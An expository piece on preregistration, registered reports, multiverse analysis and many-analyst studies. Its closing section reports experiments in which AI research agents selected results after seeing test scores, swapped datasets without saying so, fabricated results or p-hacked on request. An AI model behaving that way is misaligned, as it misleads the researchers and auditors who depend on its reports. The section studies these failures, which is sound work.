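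*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) provides a more general template for experiments in which AI systems replace human participants. Michelle Vaccaro asks researchers to record the exact version of the model, the full text of its instructions, its settings, and how they will handle refusals or garbled answers. To show why these details matter, she simulated an experiment on anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to drift towards a number someone has just seen. Across 2,430 combinations of reasonable choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse.

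Her template also includes questions about what the researcher did before registering: how many versions of the instructions she tried and which models she tested. Fifteen attempts may be good preparation, but a reader who knows about them will be less surprised that the fifteenth worked. The template still depends on the researcher to count her attempts and report them honestly.

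## Registered reports

A registered report is an article that a journal agrees to publish before the results exist. The agreement is meant to stop journals from rejecting studies with dull results, and authors from shelving them because they expect rejection, which preregistration alone can't do. The psychologist Chris Chambers helped to introduce the format at the journal *Cortex* in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

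### Two rounds of review

If the memory psychologist chose to submit a registered report, she would send a journal her introduction, hypotheses, methods and planned analyses before recruiting anyone. Reviewers would consider whether the question is worth asking and whether her study could answer it. They would probably object to the sample size, since 50 people per group gives her only a 50 percent chance of detecting a gain of 2 words. Many journals ask for 90 percent power for these reports, which would require about 130 people per group.

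Once the reviewers are satisfied with the revised plan, the journal gives the researcher in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish the paper whatever the results, provided she follows the plan and her interpretation fits the evidence. She then registers the plan, runs the study and submits the full paper for a second round of review. Chambers and Tzavella (2022) explain in *The past, present and future of Registered Reports* that reviewers at this stage check whether she kept to the plan and whether her conclusions follow from the data. They may not reopen questions of theory or methods, and the editor may not reject the paper because of its results. She can add unplanned analyses if she labels them as unplanned. Changes to the plan must be minor and need the editor's approval, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*.

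The journal can still reject a badly run study if it fails quality checks that the journal and the author agreed on in the first round. Here the journal might require that the trained volunteers attend at least 80 percent of their sessions, because a null result would mean little if most of them had not attended. The checks have to be independent of the main hypothesis, or they would become another way to reject null results. Rejections at this stage seem to be very rare. Chambers and Tzavella report none at three journals where Chambers edits registered reports.

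### What changes for authors, reviewers and journals

In the original study, the psychologist had a reason to remove the volunteer who recalled 7 words, because p = 0.04 is easier to publish than p = 0.09. With in-principle acceptance, she can publish either figure, and removing him would break the plan and put publication at risk. She may still hope for a striking result, which could help her win a grant or a job.

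Reviewers normally see a study when it is too late to change anything except the write-up, but in the first round of a registered report, their criticism can improve the design. The journal must select studies before anyone knows the results, though it can still judge the importance of the question, as *PLOS Biology* and *Nature Human Behaviour* do. Some editors have feared that publishing more null results would reduce their journals' citations. An early analysis of 70 registered reports found that they were cited as often as comparable articles, or slightly more.

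An author could still abandon her study after a null result, but she would be throwing away a guaranteed publication.

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed the idea behind registered reports in 1966, when he suggested that journals judge research on its procedures alone. Michael Mahoney recommended much the same in 1976 after finding that reviewers were too easily swayed by results, as *Pre-registration and Registered Reports* recounts. A parapsychology journal was the first to try the idea, and published registered reports from 1976 until 1992.

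Results-blind review is a weaker version of registered reports. The author finishes the study first, but the reviewers and editor decide on the paper without seeing the results. At least 13 journals, mostly in psychology and management, had adopted it when Chambers and Tzavella wrote. It removes the journal's bias towards positive results and doesn't delay the research. But reviewers can't improve a study that is already over, and a psychologist who had deleted one of 100 volunteers would submit a description of a study with 99.

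### How often the hypotheses succeed

If journals and authors normally select positive results, registered reports should contain fewer of them. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared all 71 registered reports in psychology that they could find, up to November 2018, with a random sample of 152 standard articles that tested hypotheses. They looked only at the first hypothesis in each article, which was supported in 96 percent of the standard articles and 44 percent of the registered reports.

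Two later comparisons matched the articles more closely. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) paired each of 170 registered reports in psychology, health and related fields with two standard articles from the same journal and period. It excluded articles without hypotheses and counted every hypothesis in the rest. *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), itself a registered report, made a similar comparison in sport and exercise science.

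| Comparison | What it counted | Registered reports | Standard articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Articles whose first hypothesis found support | 44% of 71 | 96% of 152 |
| O'Mahony | Average share of an article's hypotheses with full or partial support | 46% across 140 | 78% across 241 |
| Tsai and colleagues | Articles whose first hypothesis found support | 70% of 10 | 86% of 59 |
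| Tsai and colleagues | All hypotheses that found support | 54% of 41 | 79% of 162 |

The sport science result is the weakest of these because it rests on only ten registered reports, so each one moves the first-hypothesis rate by 10 percentage points. Tsai and colleagues give p = 0.095 for the difference in that rate, apparently from a one-sided test, since a two-sided test on the same counts gives about 0.19. The difference across all hypotheses is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but hypotheses in one paper tend to succeed or fail together, so the 41 from these ten papers provide less information than 41 independent hypotheses would.

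O'Mahony's gap is smaller than the one Scheel and colleagues found, mainly because her standard articles had a lower success rate. One possible reason is that standard articles tend to put their successful hypotheses first, which would inflate any count that stops at the first hypothesis. Her coders knew which articles were registered reports, and this could have influenced their judgements of partial support. However, counting only full support leaves a similar gap, at 35 percent for registered reports against 62 percent for standard articles.

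### Is the format responsible?

Authors choose whether to submit a registered report, so registered reports and standard articles may differ in other ways. For example, many registered reports are replications. An earlier version of the psychology comparison, *Positive result rates in psychology*, found that 42 of 68 registered reports contained a replication, while none of the standard articles did. Replications often fail, so they probably lowered the success rate of registered reports, but not by enough to explain the gap with standard articles. Registered reports of original work supported their first hypothesis 54 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for replications, and leaving out the replications narrows the gap from 53 percentage points to 42.

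In *Improving research on developmental psychopathology with Registered Reports*, Syed and Frankenhuis (2025) mention another comparison without replications, in which Liu and colleagues found a gap of only 23 points (63 against 86 percent). Syed and Frankenhuis distrust this result because Liu and colleagues recorded only 89 percent of the registered reports as preregistered, when all registered reports are preregistered by definition.

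Authors may also save the format for risky hypotheses, since a guarantee of publication is worth most to someone who expects to be wrong. Nobody has yet compared how plausible the hypotheses were beforehand. Some arithmetic helps, though. If 46 percent of the hypotheses in registered reports are true and the studies have 90 percent power, the expected success rate is

0.46 × 0.90 + 0.54 × 0.05 = 0.44.

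Selection of results is therefore not needed to explain the observed rate in registered reports, but the 96 percent rate in standard articles is too high to explain by low-risk hypotheses alone. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with 90 percent power would produce positive results only 90 percent of the time, and most psychology studies have had much less power than that. This calculation is rough because a paper may test its first hypothesis more than once, but a rate of 96 percent is still very hard to reach without some selection. Riskier hypotheses in registered reports could explain part of the gap between the two rates, but hardly all of it.

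A third possibility is that registered reports attract unusually careful researchers, who would have reported their failures anyway. Ordinary preregistration should then attract them too, but the preregistered psychology studies that van den Akker and colleagues examined had no fewer positive results than studies that weren't preregistered. That comparison had problems, and the two groups of authors may differ, but it suggests that the journal's promise to publish matters more than the author's character or having a plan. Pick, Takola and colleagues, in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, likewise judge the evidence for registered reports to be much clearer than the evidence for preregistration.

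Journals that offer the format may also have stricter rules for all their articles. Scheel and colleagues' comparison could not account for that possibility, because only three of the journals in their data had published both kinds of article. O'Mahony accounted for it by matching articles within journals, and she still found a large gap.

Registered reports were rated at least as highly as standard papers on all 19 criteria in *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports* (Soderberg, Errington and colleagues, 2021). The study asked 353 researchers to rate 29 registered reports and 57 standard papers on similar topics. In about half of the pairs, the two papers shared a lead author or a journal, which reduces the chance that better researchers or stricter editors explain the ratings. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*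 describes how the researchers gave eight of their 19 ratings before seeing the results, so they could not lower those ratings because of a null finding. Registered reports did much better on the rigour of the methods and on overall quality, and about the same on novelty and creativity.

The pattern held among raters who said they were sceptical or neutral about the format. But the blinding was only partial, so some raters may have recognised the registered reports, and ratings of rigour are subjective. Registered reports also did better on a more objective check. Analysts could reproduce the results of 57 percent of 35 psychology registered reports with open data and code, compared with 31 percent in an earlier study of regular articles.

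Only a trial that randomly assigned papers to the format could separate its effect from the choices of the people who use it. Nosek and colleagues (2022) proposed one in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*, but so far nobody has run it. The closest is the Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project*, which offers acceptance in principle at the revision stage. When a reviewer asks for new data or analyses, randomly chosen authors submit a plan for the extra work, and the journal accepts the paper in principle if it approves the plan. The other authors revise as usual. By the end of May 2025, the pilot had randomised 24 manuscripts at seven journals, and five had reached a final decision. This showed that journals can run such a trial, but the sample was far too small to measure an effect on selective reporting. Even a large version would test only revisions, which happen after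 the author has most of her results.

### Delay, uptake and exploratory research

The most obvious drawback is the wait before the research can start. Chambers and Tzavella put it at several months, which a researcher on a one-year contract may not have. Clinical researchers can get stuck going back and forth between the journal and an ethics committee, because each insists on approving the exact plan, including any change the other asks for. Syed and Frankenhuis reply that authors save time later because they don't have to submit a finished paper to one journal after another. They admit that there are no good data on which route is faster overall.

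Journals have tried several ways to shorten the wait. Some line up reviewers for a fixed date while the author is still writing the plan. During the COVID-19 pandemic, nearly 900 scientists joined a network of reviewers willing to assess a plan within 24 to 48 hours. Other journals have reviewed plans jointly with a funder, so one assessment can secure both funding and a promise to publish.

Uptake has been slow. Chambers and Tzavella counted 295 journals that offered registered reports, but only 81 had published any, for a total of 483 articles. Many of the others had adopted the format only recently. Pick and colleagues report that uptake is very low in ecology and evolutionary biology, where an informal survey found that fewer than 1 percent of studies in 2023 had even a preregistration. At *Cortex*, doctoral students and postdocs led 78 percent of the registered reports submitted, compared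 with 67 percent of regular articles, although the large samples and the wait might be expected to put off junior researchers in particular.

Registered reports suit some research badly. A chemical biologist may design each experiment within days of seeing the last one, and can't wait months for review each time. The format also doesn't help someone who is searching a dataset for ideas and has no prediction to test. Syed and Frankenhuis agree that such work belongs in other formats, though they find that researchers who call their work exploratory often have clear expectations.

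Registered reports can use existing data, but then the reviewers have to rely on the author's account of what she has already seen. She can reduce that reliance by testing her hypotheses on a part of the data she has not yet opened. Reviewers may also find a fatal flaw in the design, which nobody can fix after the data have been collected.

### Judging a method before seeing its result

A registered report moves most of the burden of review to the first round. If the reviewers overlook a weakness then and notice it later in the finished paper, they can normally only ask the author to discuss it. Chambers and Tzavella allow an exception for severe errors that the editor, authors and reviewers all acknowledge. The strictness is justified because people find flaws more readily in studies whose results they dislike, but it means that a journal will sometimes have to publish a study that its own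 reviewers now think is flawed. A review of research on registered reports, *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), concluded that the format's benefits may depend on how well the reviewing is done, and that this has been studied too little.

Reviewers of registered reports don't always demand precise hypotheses. O'Mahony expected hypotheses to be clearer in registered reports than in standard articles, but coders could clearly identify an average of 69 percent of the hypotheses in a registered report and 68 percent in a standard article. HARKing may have raised the figure for standard articles, because a hypothesis written to fit a result can be very exact. In a small comparison of 12 articles of each kind, she found some signs of HARKing in the standard articles and none in the registered reports. Even so, a vague hypothesis that passes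 the first round of review lets the author decide later what counts as support.

Readers can check for this only if they can see the approved plan. In 2018, only half of 70 journals offering registered reports required authors to make the plan public, partly because other journals had copied the rules of *Cortex*, which did not require it at first. By the time of Chambers and Tzavella's review, 87 percent of 213 journals with published policies did.

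Authors don't always follow their public plans. The psychologist Peter Clayson and his team examined brain-recording studies that were either preregistered or registered reports. Of the 92 that had led to published papers, only 15 fully matched their plans, according to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*. Clayson suspects that busy researchers neglect to report small changes, and doesn't take the mismatches as a sign of fraud. His count combines the two kinds of study, so it doesn't show how many of the mismatches were in registered reports, which go through a second round of review meant mainly to catch them.

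## Multiverse analysis

In a multiverse analysis, a researcher runs every reasonable combination of analysis choices and reports all the results. This can show whether another reasonable analysis would have given a different answer, which a preregistration or registered report can't do because it commits the researcher to one analysis. If the memory psychologist had preregistered dropping anyone more than 2.5 standard deviations from their group's average, she could have honestly reported p = 0.04, while a colleague who had preregistered keeping everyone would have reported p = 0.09 from the same 100 people.

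### Twenty-four analyses of the memory study

Suppose the psychologist thinks three outlier rules are defensible. She could keep everyone, drop anyone more than 2.5 standard deviations from the group average, or drop the highest and lowest scorer in each group. For the outcome, she could count the words each volunteer recalled, or subtract wrong guesses from that count. She could adjust for age, education, both or neither. That makes 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 analyses, which might give these p-values:

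| Outcome and outlier rule | No covariates | Age | Education | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words recalled, keep everyone | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Words recalled, drop beyond 2.5 SD | **0.04** | 0.06 | **0.04** | 0.06 |
| Words recalled, drop highest and lowest | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Words minus wrong guesses, keep everyone | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Words minus wrong guesses, drop beyond 2.5 SD | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
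| Words minus wrong guesses, drop highest and lowest | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

Only two of the 24 results are significant. Both come from analyses that drop the man who recalled 7 words, ignore wrong guesses and leave out age. The table also shows that subtracting wrong guesses changes the p-value much more than adjusting for education does.

Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) introduced the method under this name in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* and applied it to the 2013 paper on voting that defined peak fertility differently from the study of red and pink shirts. In the voting paper's first study, of 275 women, fertility appeared to make single women less religious and women in relationships more religious (p = 0.012).

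Steegen and colleagues first listed the choices involved in preparing the data, taking the alternatives from the original researchers' other publications where they could.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Which days of the cycle count as fertile | 5 |
| How to estimate the start of the next period | 2 |
| Who counts as single | 3 |
| Whether to exclude irregular cycles, and by which measure | 3 |
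| Whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates | 2 |

These options make 180 combinations. The team dropped 60 that were inconsistent, such as using one measure of cycle length to estimate the next period and a different one to decide whom to exclude. They then ran the original analysis on each of the remaining 120 datasets. Seven gave a significant result, and the other p-values were spread from 0.05 to 1. If fertility had no effect, about six would be significant on average.

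The second study, of 502 women, allowed 210 combinations. Between 42 and 57 percent of these gave significant results for religiosity, social attitudes, voting and donations. Steegen and colleagues displayed the p-values in a grid, which showed that much of the variation came from one badly worded answer on the questionnaire, "dating or involved with only one partner". The effect on social attitudes was nearly always significant when they counted the women who chose this answer as single, as the original researchers had, but disappeared when they counted them as being in relationships.

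A clearer question would have removed that choice and cut the two multiverses to 40 and 70 combinations.

### Testing all the results together

A multiverse can contain many significant results by chance, because its analyses share most of their data. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, proposed a joint test that accounts for this. They first plot the estimates from smallest to largest as a specification curve, marking under each one the choices that produced it. They then calculate how often chance alone would produce a set of results at least as strong.

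Simonsohn and colleagues tried the method on a 2014 paper that claimed that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because the public takes them less seriously. Critics had published four letters in the same journal objecting to the paper's analysis. Simonsohn and colleagues found 1,728 reasonable analyses, which varied in the storms they included, the measure of femininity, the covariates and the statistical model. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one death fewer to 12 more. It was in the predicted direction in 1,704 analyses but statistically significant in only 37.

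To see what chance would produce, they shuffled the names among the hurricanes, so any remaining link between names and deaths was accidental. They did this 500 times and ran all 1,728 analyses each time. In 425 of the shuffled datasets, at least 37 analyses were significant, so the joint p-value was

425 / 500 = 0.85.

Nearly all the estimates had the same sign, but even that was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Every analysis used much the same storms, so a chance pattern in the data that raised one estimate tended to raise most of the others.

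One finding from a well-known experiment on job applications was more robust. The researchers had sent employers fictitious CVs and reported that applicants with distinctively Black names received fewer calls. This result was significant in 85 of 90 analyses, with a joint p-value below 0.002. They also claimed that a stronger CV helped Black applicants less, but that result was significant in only 13. Its joint p-value was 0.16 when Simonsohn and colleagues counted significant results and 0.03 when they used the median effect. Choosing between these summaries after seeing both is also p-hacking, so it is safer to choose one in advance.

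The psychologist could test her 24 analyses in the same way, by shuffling the labels "trained" and "untrained" among her volunteers. If 45 of 500 shuffles gave two or more significant results, her joint p-value would be 0.09. Shuffling is justified here because she assigned people to groups at random. Other kinds of study need a different resampling method.

### Many teams, one dataset

Real researchers might not choose most of the analyses in a multiverse. In many-analyst studies, by contrast, independent researchers receive the same data and question, and each decides how to answer it.

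In the best-known example, *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams (61 analysts) to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' estimates ranged from an odds ratio of 0.89 to one of 2.93, where 1 means no difference, and the median was 1.31. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. The teams used 21 different sets of covariates. Peer ratings of the quality of the analyses did not explain the variation in results.

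In a larger project published in 2022, Nate Breznau and his collaborators asked 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams ran more than 1,200 statistical models. About 25 percent showed a significant reduction in support, 17 percent showed a significant increase, and 58 percent showed no significant effect. The organisers recorded the decisions each team had made, but more than 95 percent of the variation in the estimates remained unexplained.

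Some of this variation probably arises because teams interpret the question differently. *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* (Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, 2026) cites a reanalysis of the red-card project by Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl, who found that the results varied much less when they kept only the analyses that plausibly estimated the same quantity. For example, whether darker-skinned players receive more red cards is a different question from whether they receive more than lighter-skinned players in the same position. But published papers are often vague about such distinctions too, so the confusion is a useful finding about how researchers work.

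Organisers may also have picked questions on which analysts were likely to disagree. SCORE's robustness study drew on a much broader range of research. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues took one claim from each of 100 papers and gave it, with the original data, to at least five analysts. In total, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses.

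| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Reanalyses within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect | 34% |
| Reanalyses within 0.20 standard deviations | 57% |
| Reanalyses that reached the original conclusion | 74% |
| Reanalyses that found no effect or were inconclusive | 24% |
| Reanalyses that found the opposite effect | 2% |
| Claims that every analyst upheld | 34% |
| Claims that more than half of the analysts upheld | 80% |

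The 0.05 band is very strict. In the memory study it would be a quarter of a word, so a reanalysis that put the benefit at 1.4 words instead of 1.7 would fall outside it. Agreement on the conclusion matters more to most readers. If each analyst had been 74 percent likely to support any given claim, all five would have upheld about 22 percent of the claims (0.74⁵). The actual figure was 34 percent, so the disagreements were concentrated in some of the papers.

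Nearly half of the claims from experiments were upheld by every analyst, compared with less than a third of those from observational studies, where researchers usually have more choices to make. Analysts who rated themselves as more expert agreed with the original results no more often, and agreement was no higher for studies with larger samples.

Effects also tended to be smaller in the reanalyses, with a median of 0.35 standard deviations compared with 0.43 in the original papers. This could be because the original authors favoured analyses that gave large effects or because the new analysts favoured ones that gave small effects, and the data fit either explanation.

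The sample probably makes the literature look more robust than it is. Aczel and colleagues needed papers with obtainable data, and they excluded those whose results the programme had tried and failed to reproduce. The analysts could also read the original paper, which may have steered them towards its methods. But some may have made mistakes or wanted to find something new, so a reanalysis that disagrees with the original is not necessarily better.

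### Why the share of agreeing results is not a probability

The share of analyses in a multiverse that support a claim depends on which analyses someone listed, and those are not a random sample. If 74 percent of them support a claim, it is a mistake to conclude that the claim has a 74 percent chance of being true. Rohrer and colleagues discuss this mistake under the name "illusion of probability".

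The psychologist could raise her share of significant results without inventing data or hiding any choice she still considers reasonable. Two of her 24 analyses are significant, which is 8 percent. If she decides that subtracting wrong guesses is a poor way to score memory, she has 2 out of 12. She might add that random assignment makes adjusting for age unnecessary, which leaves 2 out of 6. Finally, she could argue that dropping the highest and lowest scorers wastes good data, which leaves 2 out of 4. Each argument is respectable, but together they raise the share to 50 percent with no change in the data. A hostile critic could instead add more ways to penalise guessing until the share was close to zero.

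A researcher who impartially includes every analysis can also reach the wrong conclusion. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, simulated a study of 300 people in which inflammation increased depression, with a true effect of 0.20. They combined 19 ways of using four blood markers to measure inflammation, 16 sets of covariates and four outlier rules, which gave 1,216 analyses. The median effect was 0.01, and only 27 percent of the results were significant. A reader would naturally conclude that inflammation had little or no effect.

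Much of the trouble came from adjusting for fatigue, which half of the 16 covariate sets included. In the simulation, inflammation and depression both made people tired. Among people who are equally tired, those with little inflammation are more likely to be depressed, because something else must be causing their fatigue. Adjusting for fatigue therefore creates a spurious negative link between inflammation and depression, which hides the real positive one.

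Del Giudice and Gangestad then kept only the analyses they could justify from what the simulated researchers knew about the measures and causes. Only 12 remained. They formed two separate sets of six because the simulated researchers did not know whether fatigue was a result or a cause of depression. The six that left fatigue out were all significant, with effects between 0.14 and 0.16, a little below 0.20 because the blood markers measured inflammation imperfectly. A careful researcher would therefore have rejected about 99 percent of the analyses in the original multiverse.

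When researchers combine options, a few bad ones can affect most of the combinations. With five decisions, each offering one good option and one bad one, only one of the 32 combinations contains no bad option. But removing bad options takes knowledge of the subject, and experts often disagree.

In 2019, for example, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski ran a specification curve analysis on three large datasets and concluded that the link between teenagers' use of digital technology and their well-being was small. Jean Twenge and her colleagues disputed some of their choices, ran their own specification curve analysis on the same datasets, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and girls' well-being. Del Giudice and Gangestad also criticise the 2019 analysis for measuring well-being with thousands of combinations of questionnaire items. They estimate that a single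 item from one 25-item questionnaire had a reliability of about 0.14, compared with 0.80 for the whole questionnaire. Unreliable measures tend to make real associations look weaker, so including so many of them would have pulled the typical estimate towards zero.

One alternative to counting results is to treat every result from a justified analysis as possible, however rare. This avoids false precision, but it often leaves a range too wide to be useful. It also gives a lot of power to whoever decides that an odd analysis is justified.

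### A way to expose choices

*The Many Worlds of Analysis*, an introductory chapter on multiverse analysis, argues that the method can show how far a result comes from the data and how far from the researcher's judgement. The simulated study of inflammation suggests that this is too optimistic, since the researcher's opinions about causes determine which analyses belong in the set.

Rohrer and colleagues defend a more modest use of the multiverse, mainly as a tool for reflection and criticism, and warn against taking it too seriously as a way to reach conclusions. It is especially useful against forking paths. A critic can run the reasonable alternatives and show how much the result changes, without having to find out which analyses a researcher tried or guess what she would have done with other data. Beall and Tracy could have answered Gelman by showing the results for every reasonable combination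 of fertile days, colours and exclusions.

The method can also support a conclusion when nearly every analysis agrees. Rohrer had earlier used it to examine whether birth order affects narrow personality traits, such as willingness to take risks. For almost all traits, most analyses found no significant difference. The full set of results also showed which analyses a researcher could have picked to report an effect.

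Publishing the whole set of analyses makes selective reporting harder but doesn't prevent it. A researcher can leave out a disappointing multiverse as easily as a disappointing analysis, and few readers will check the reasoning behind hundreds of results. Hullman notes in *What a multiverse good for anyway?* (2026), a blog post about the paper, that AI agents can already generate those results with little effort. Preregistering the list of analyses would make it harder for researchers to steer the results, and explaining why each option is included would let readers challenge its inclusion.

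### Flaws that every analysis shares

A multiverse varies only the choices somebody thought to include, so it can't reveal a flaw that all the analyses share. The other six analyses Del Giudice and Gangestad kept all adjusted for fatigue, which would have been reasonable if inflammation caused depression partly by making people tired. Their estimates agreed closely, ranging from −0.04 to 0.01 with none significant, but all missed the real effect. The data couldn't show which set of analyses was right, because both theories of fatigue predicted the same pattern of correlations.

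Missing data cause the same problem. If the psychologist had shared her file after deleting the man who recalled 7 words, the analyses labelled "keep everyone" would have left him out. They would have given the same results as the 2.5 SD rule, and the number of significant results would have at least doubled. A file with thirty invented volunteers would produce an even more convincing multiverse. Multiverse analysis also can't correct for a biased memory test or for unpublished studies.

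Bad luck in assigning volunteers also affects every analysis. If more people with good memories ended up in the trained group by chance, most of the 24 analyses would favour training. The joint test estimates how often such luck would produce results this strong, but the psychologist needs new volunteers to find out whether luck produced hers.

Aczel and colleagues recommend combining replication with multiverse analysis, because a replication that repeats only the original analysis would not show how the psychologist's choices affect the result. Suppose several new samples show a benefit from the training when she counts recalled words, but none when she subtracts wrong guesses. The difference between the scoring methods is then unlikely to be due to chance in one dataset, and the training may only be teaching people to guess more.

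## AI systems that analyse data and write papers

An AI system can now do most of the memory psychologist's work by itself. Given a data file and a question, it writes code, fits dozens of statistical models, picks one and drafts the paper. Nagy and colleagues left intent out of their definition of questionable research practices, so it can cover software too. Since 2025, researchers have run several experiments to look for such practices in AI work.

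A paper written by an AI can mislead because the software keeps whichever result scores best, because a user made clear which answer he wanted, or because the paper misdescribes what the system did. The cause matters because a programmer can rewrite a selection rule, for example, but can't stop users from hoping for a particular result.

### A selection step that sees the test scores

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source programs that take a research task and produce a finished paper. Both mostly do machine learning, where researchers split their data into three parts. A model learns from the training set, and the researchers compare versions of it on the validation set. They then run the chosen version once on the test set, to see how it handles data that played no part in the choice.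 Running many versions on the test set and reporting the best is much like p-hacking, because one of them will probably do well by luck.

The team invented a puzzle that the systems could not have encountered on the internet, in which they had to sort strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. The team took five attempts from each of 20 research projects per system, choosing attempts that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They showed these to the part of the system that picks the most promising attempt. Then they inverted the test scores, so that the attempt with the best training and validation results had the worst test score, and had the system choose again. Ten repeats per project gave 200 choices in each condition.

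| Rank in training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores inverted | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

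The AI Scientist v2 never picked the attempt with the worst training and validation results in the first condition, but picked it 49 percent of the time in the second. A system that ignored test scores would have chosen the same way in both. Agent Laboratory's choices changed less, and it still chose the top-ranked attempt most often.

The bias arose because the selection step had access to the test scores, although nobody had asked either program for a flattering result. Hiding the scores until the selection is made should remove the bias.

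The experiment doesn't show how much this inflates the results in finished papers. The inflation depends on the size of the test set. Suppose five methods are all truly 70 percent accurate and their errors are independent. On average, the best of the five scores will be about half a percentage point too high with a test set of 10,000 items and about 5 points too high with 100 items.

### Undisclosed changes to the data

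Luo and colleagues also checked whether the systems cheated by training on test data. They secretly flipped the labels on 20 or 30 percent of the items, so a system that hadn't trained on the test data could not score much above 80 or 70 percent on the test. In 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 scored 100 percent three times and 97 percent once.

The system had not trained on the test data. In those four runs and one other, it had used only part of the dataset it was given or had generated a new one, and its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and did not disclose it either time. Luo and colleagues think the systems favoured shortcuts that were quick to run and scored well.

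This is misreporting, and more serious than most of the practices in the Bestiary. A scientist who knowingly reported a perfect score on a standard dataset after substituting her own dataset would probably be guilty of falsification. But misconduct also requires at least recklessness, which is hard to attribute to a program and easier to attribute to a person who submits its paper without checking it.

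In other respects the systems behaved better than a determined p-hacker would. Neither trained on test data, and Luo and colleagues found no sign that either reported whichever measure of accuracy looked best. To test this, they offered two equally valid measures and arranged the errors so that one would look better. When the shape-based measure came first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported only that one in all 20 runs, whichever measure looked better. When the colour-based measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. Selecting measures by their order in the instructions is arbitrary, but it is closer to what Rubin calls a result-neutral fork than to p-hacking.

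Agent Laboratory chose datasets just as arbitrarily. Asked to pick four out of 20, it took the first four on the list 82 percent of the time. The AI Scientist v2's choices were more suspicious. When its instructions included the best previous score on each dataset, 47 percent of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18 percent without the scores.

Both programs ran on models from 2025 or earlier, which are now well behind the best. Newer models may be better at using the data they are given. They may also give less weight to test scores when choosing between attempts, but hiding the scores from them is safer than relying on that.

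### Auditing a paper with and without its log

A program can keep a trace log, a full record of what it tried, including what it discarded. Human researchers rarely have such a complete record. To test how much these logs help an auditor detect flaws, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 AI research projects for each of four flaws, half with the flaw and half without. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, audited the projects using either the paper alone or the paper with its log and code.

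| Flaw | Correct verdicts, paper alone | Correct verdicts, with log and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of dataset | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Training on test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of accuracy measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selecting results after seeing test scores | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

When the auditor had only the paper, it distinguished flawed projects from sound ones about as well as random guessing would. When it also had the log and code, it caught 67 percent of the projects flawed by selection after the fact, up from 32 percent, and it still wrongly flagged about a quarter of the sound projects.

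If one paper in ten reported results selected in this way, an auditor with that record would still be wrong about roughly 78 percent of the papers it flagged. Logs of this kind can help a journal decide which papers to examine more closely, but they aren't enough to prove that a paper's results were selected.

The systems rarely or never trained on test data or misused measures, so the team planted those flaws by hand and edited the logs to match. Real flaws may be easier or harder to find than planted ones, and human auditors might do better or worse than this model did.

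### Telling an AI analyst what to find

Unlike Luo and colleagues, who gave the programs no preferred answer, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, varied what the instructions implied about the answer. They used agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps without supervision, built on four language models. The agents tested one hypothesis for each of three datasets: the records of football referees' red cards that 29 human teams had analysed, an experiment on whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and American survey data on television news and political views. The instructions specified the quantity to estimate, so disagreements could not come from agents answering different questions.

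Each agent received one of five versions of the instructions. One was neutral, one called the hypothesis implausible, one called it plausible, one told the agent to look for supporting analyses within conventional practice, and one openly encouraged exploration in the style of p-hacking. Agents given open encouragement were 34 to 66 percentage points more likely to declare the hypothesis supported than agents told it was implausible. Calling the hypothesis plausible rather than implausible made a modest difference. Most of the gap therefore came from agents following instructions rather than from their prior expectations.

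A second AI read the full transcript of each run and rejected those with serious faults. Bertran and colleagues added this auditor because, in pilot runs, some agents had invented all their results and others had recited the published findings on referees from memory instead of analysing the data. The auditor rejected 23 percent of the neutral runs and 57 percent of those encouraged to p-hack, so reading the transcripts did expose some of the faulty work. But the framing still shifted the results among the runs that passed.

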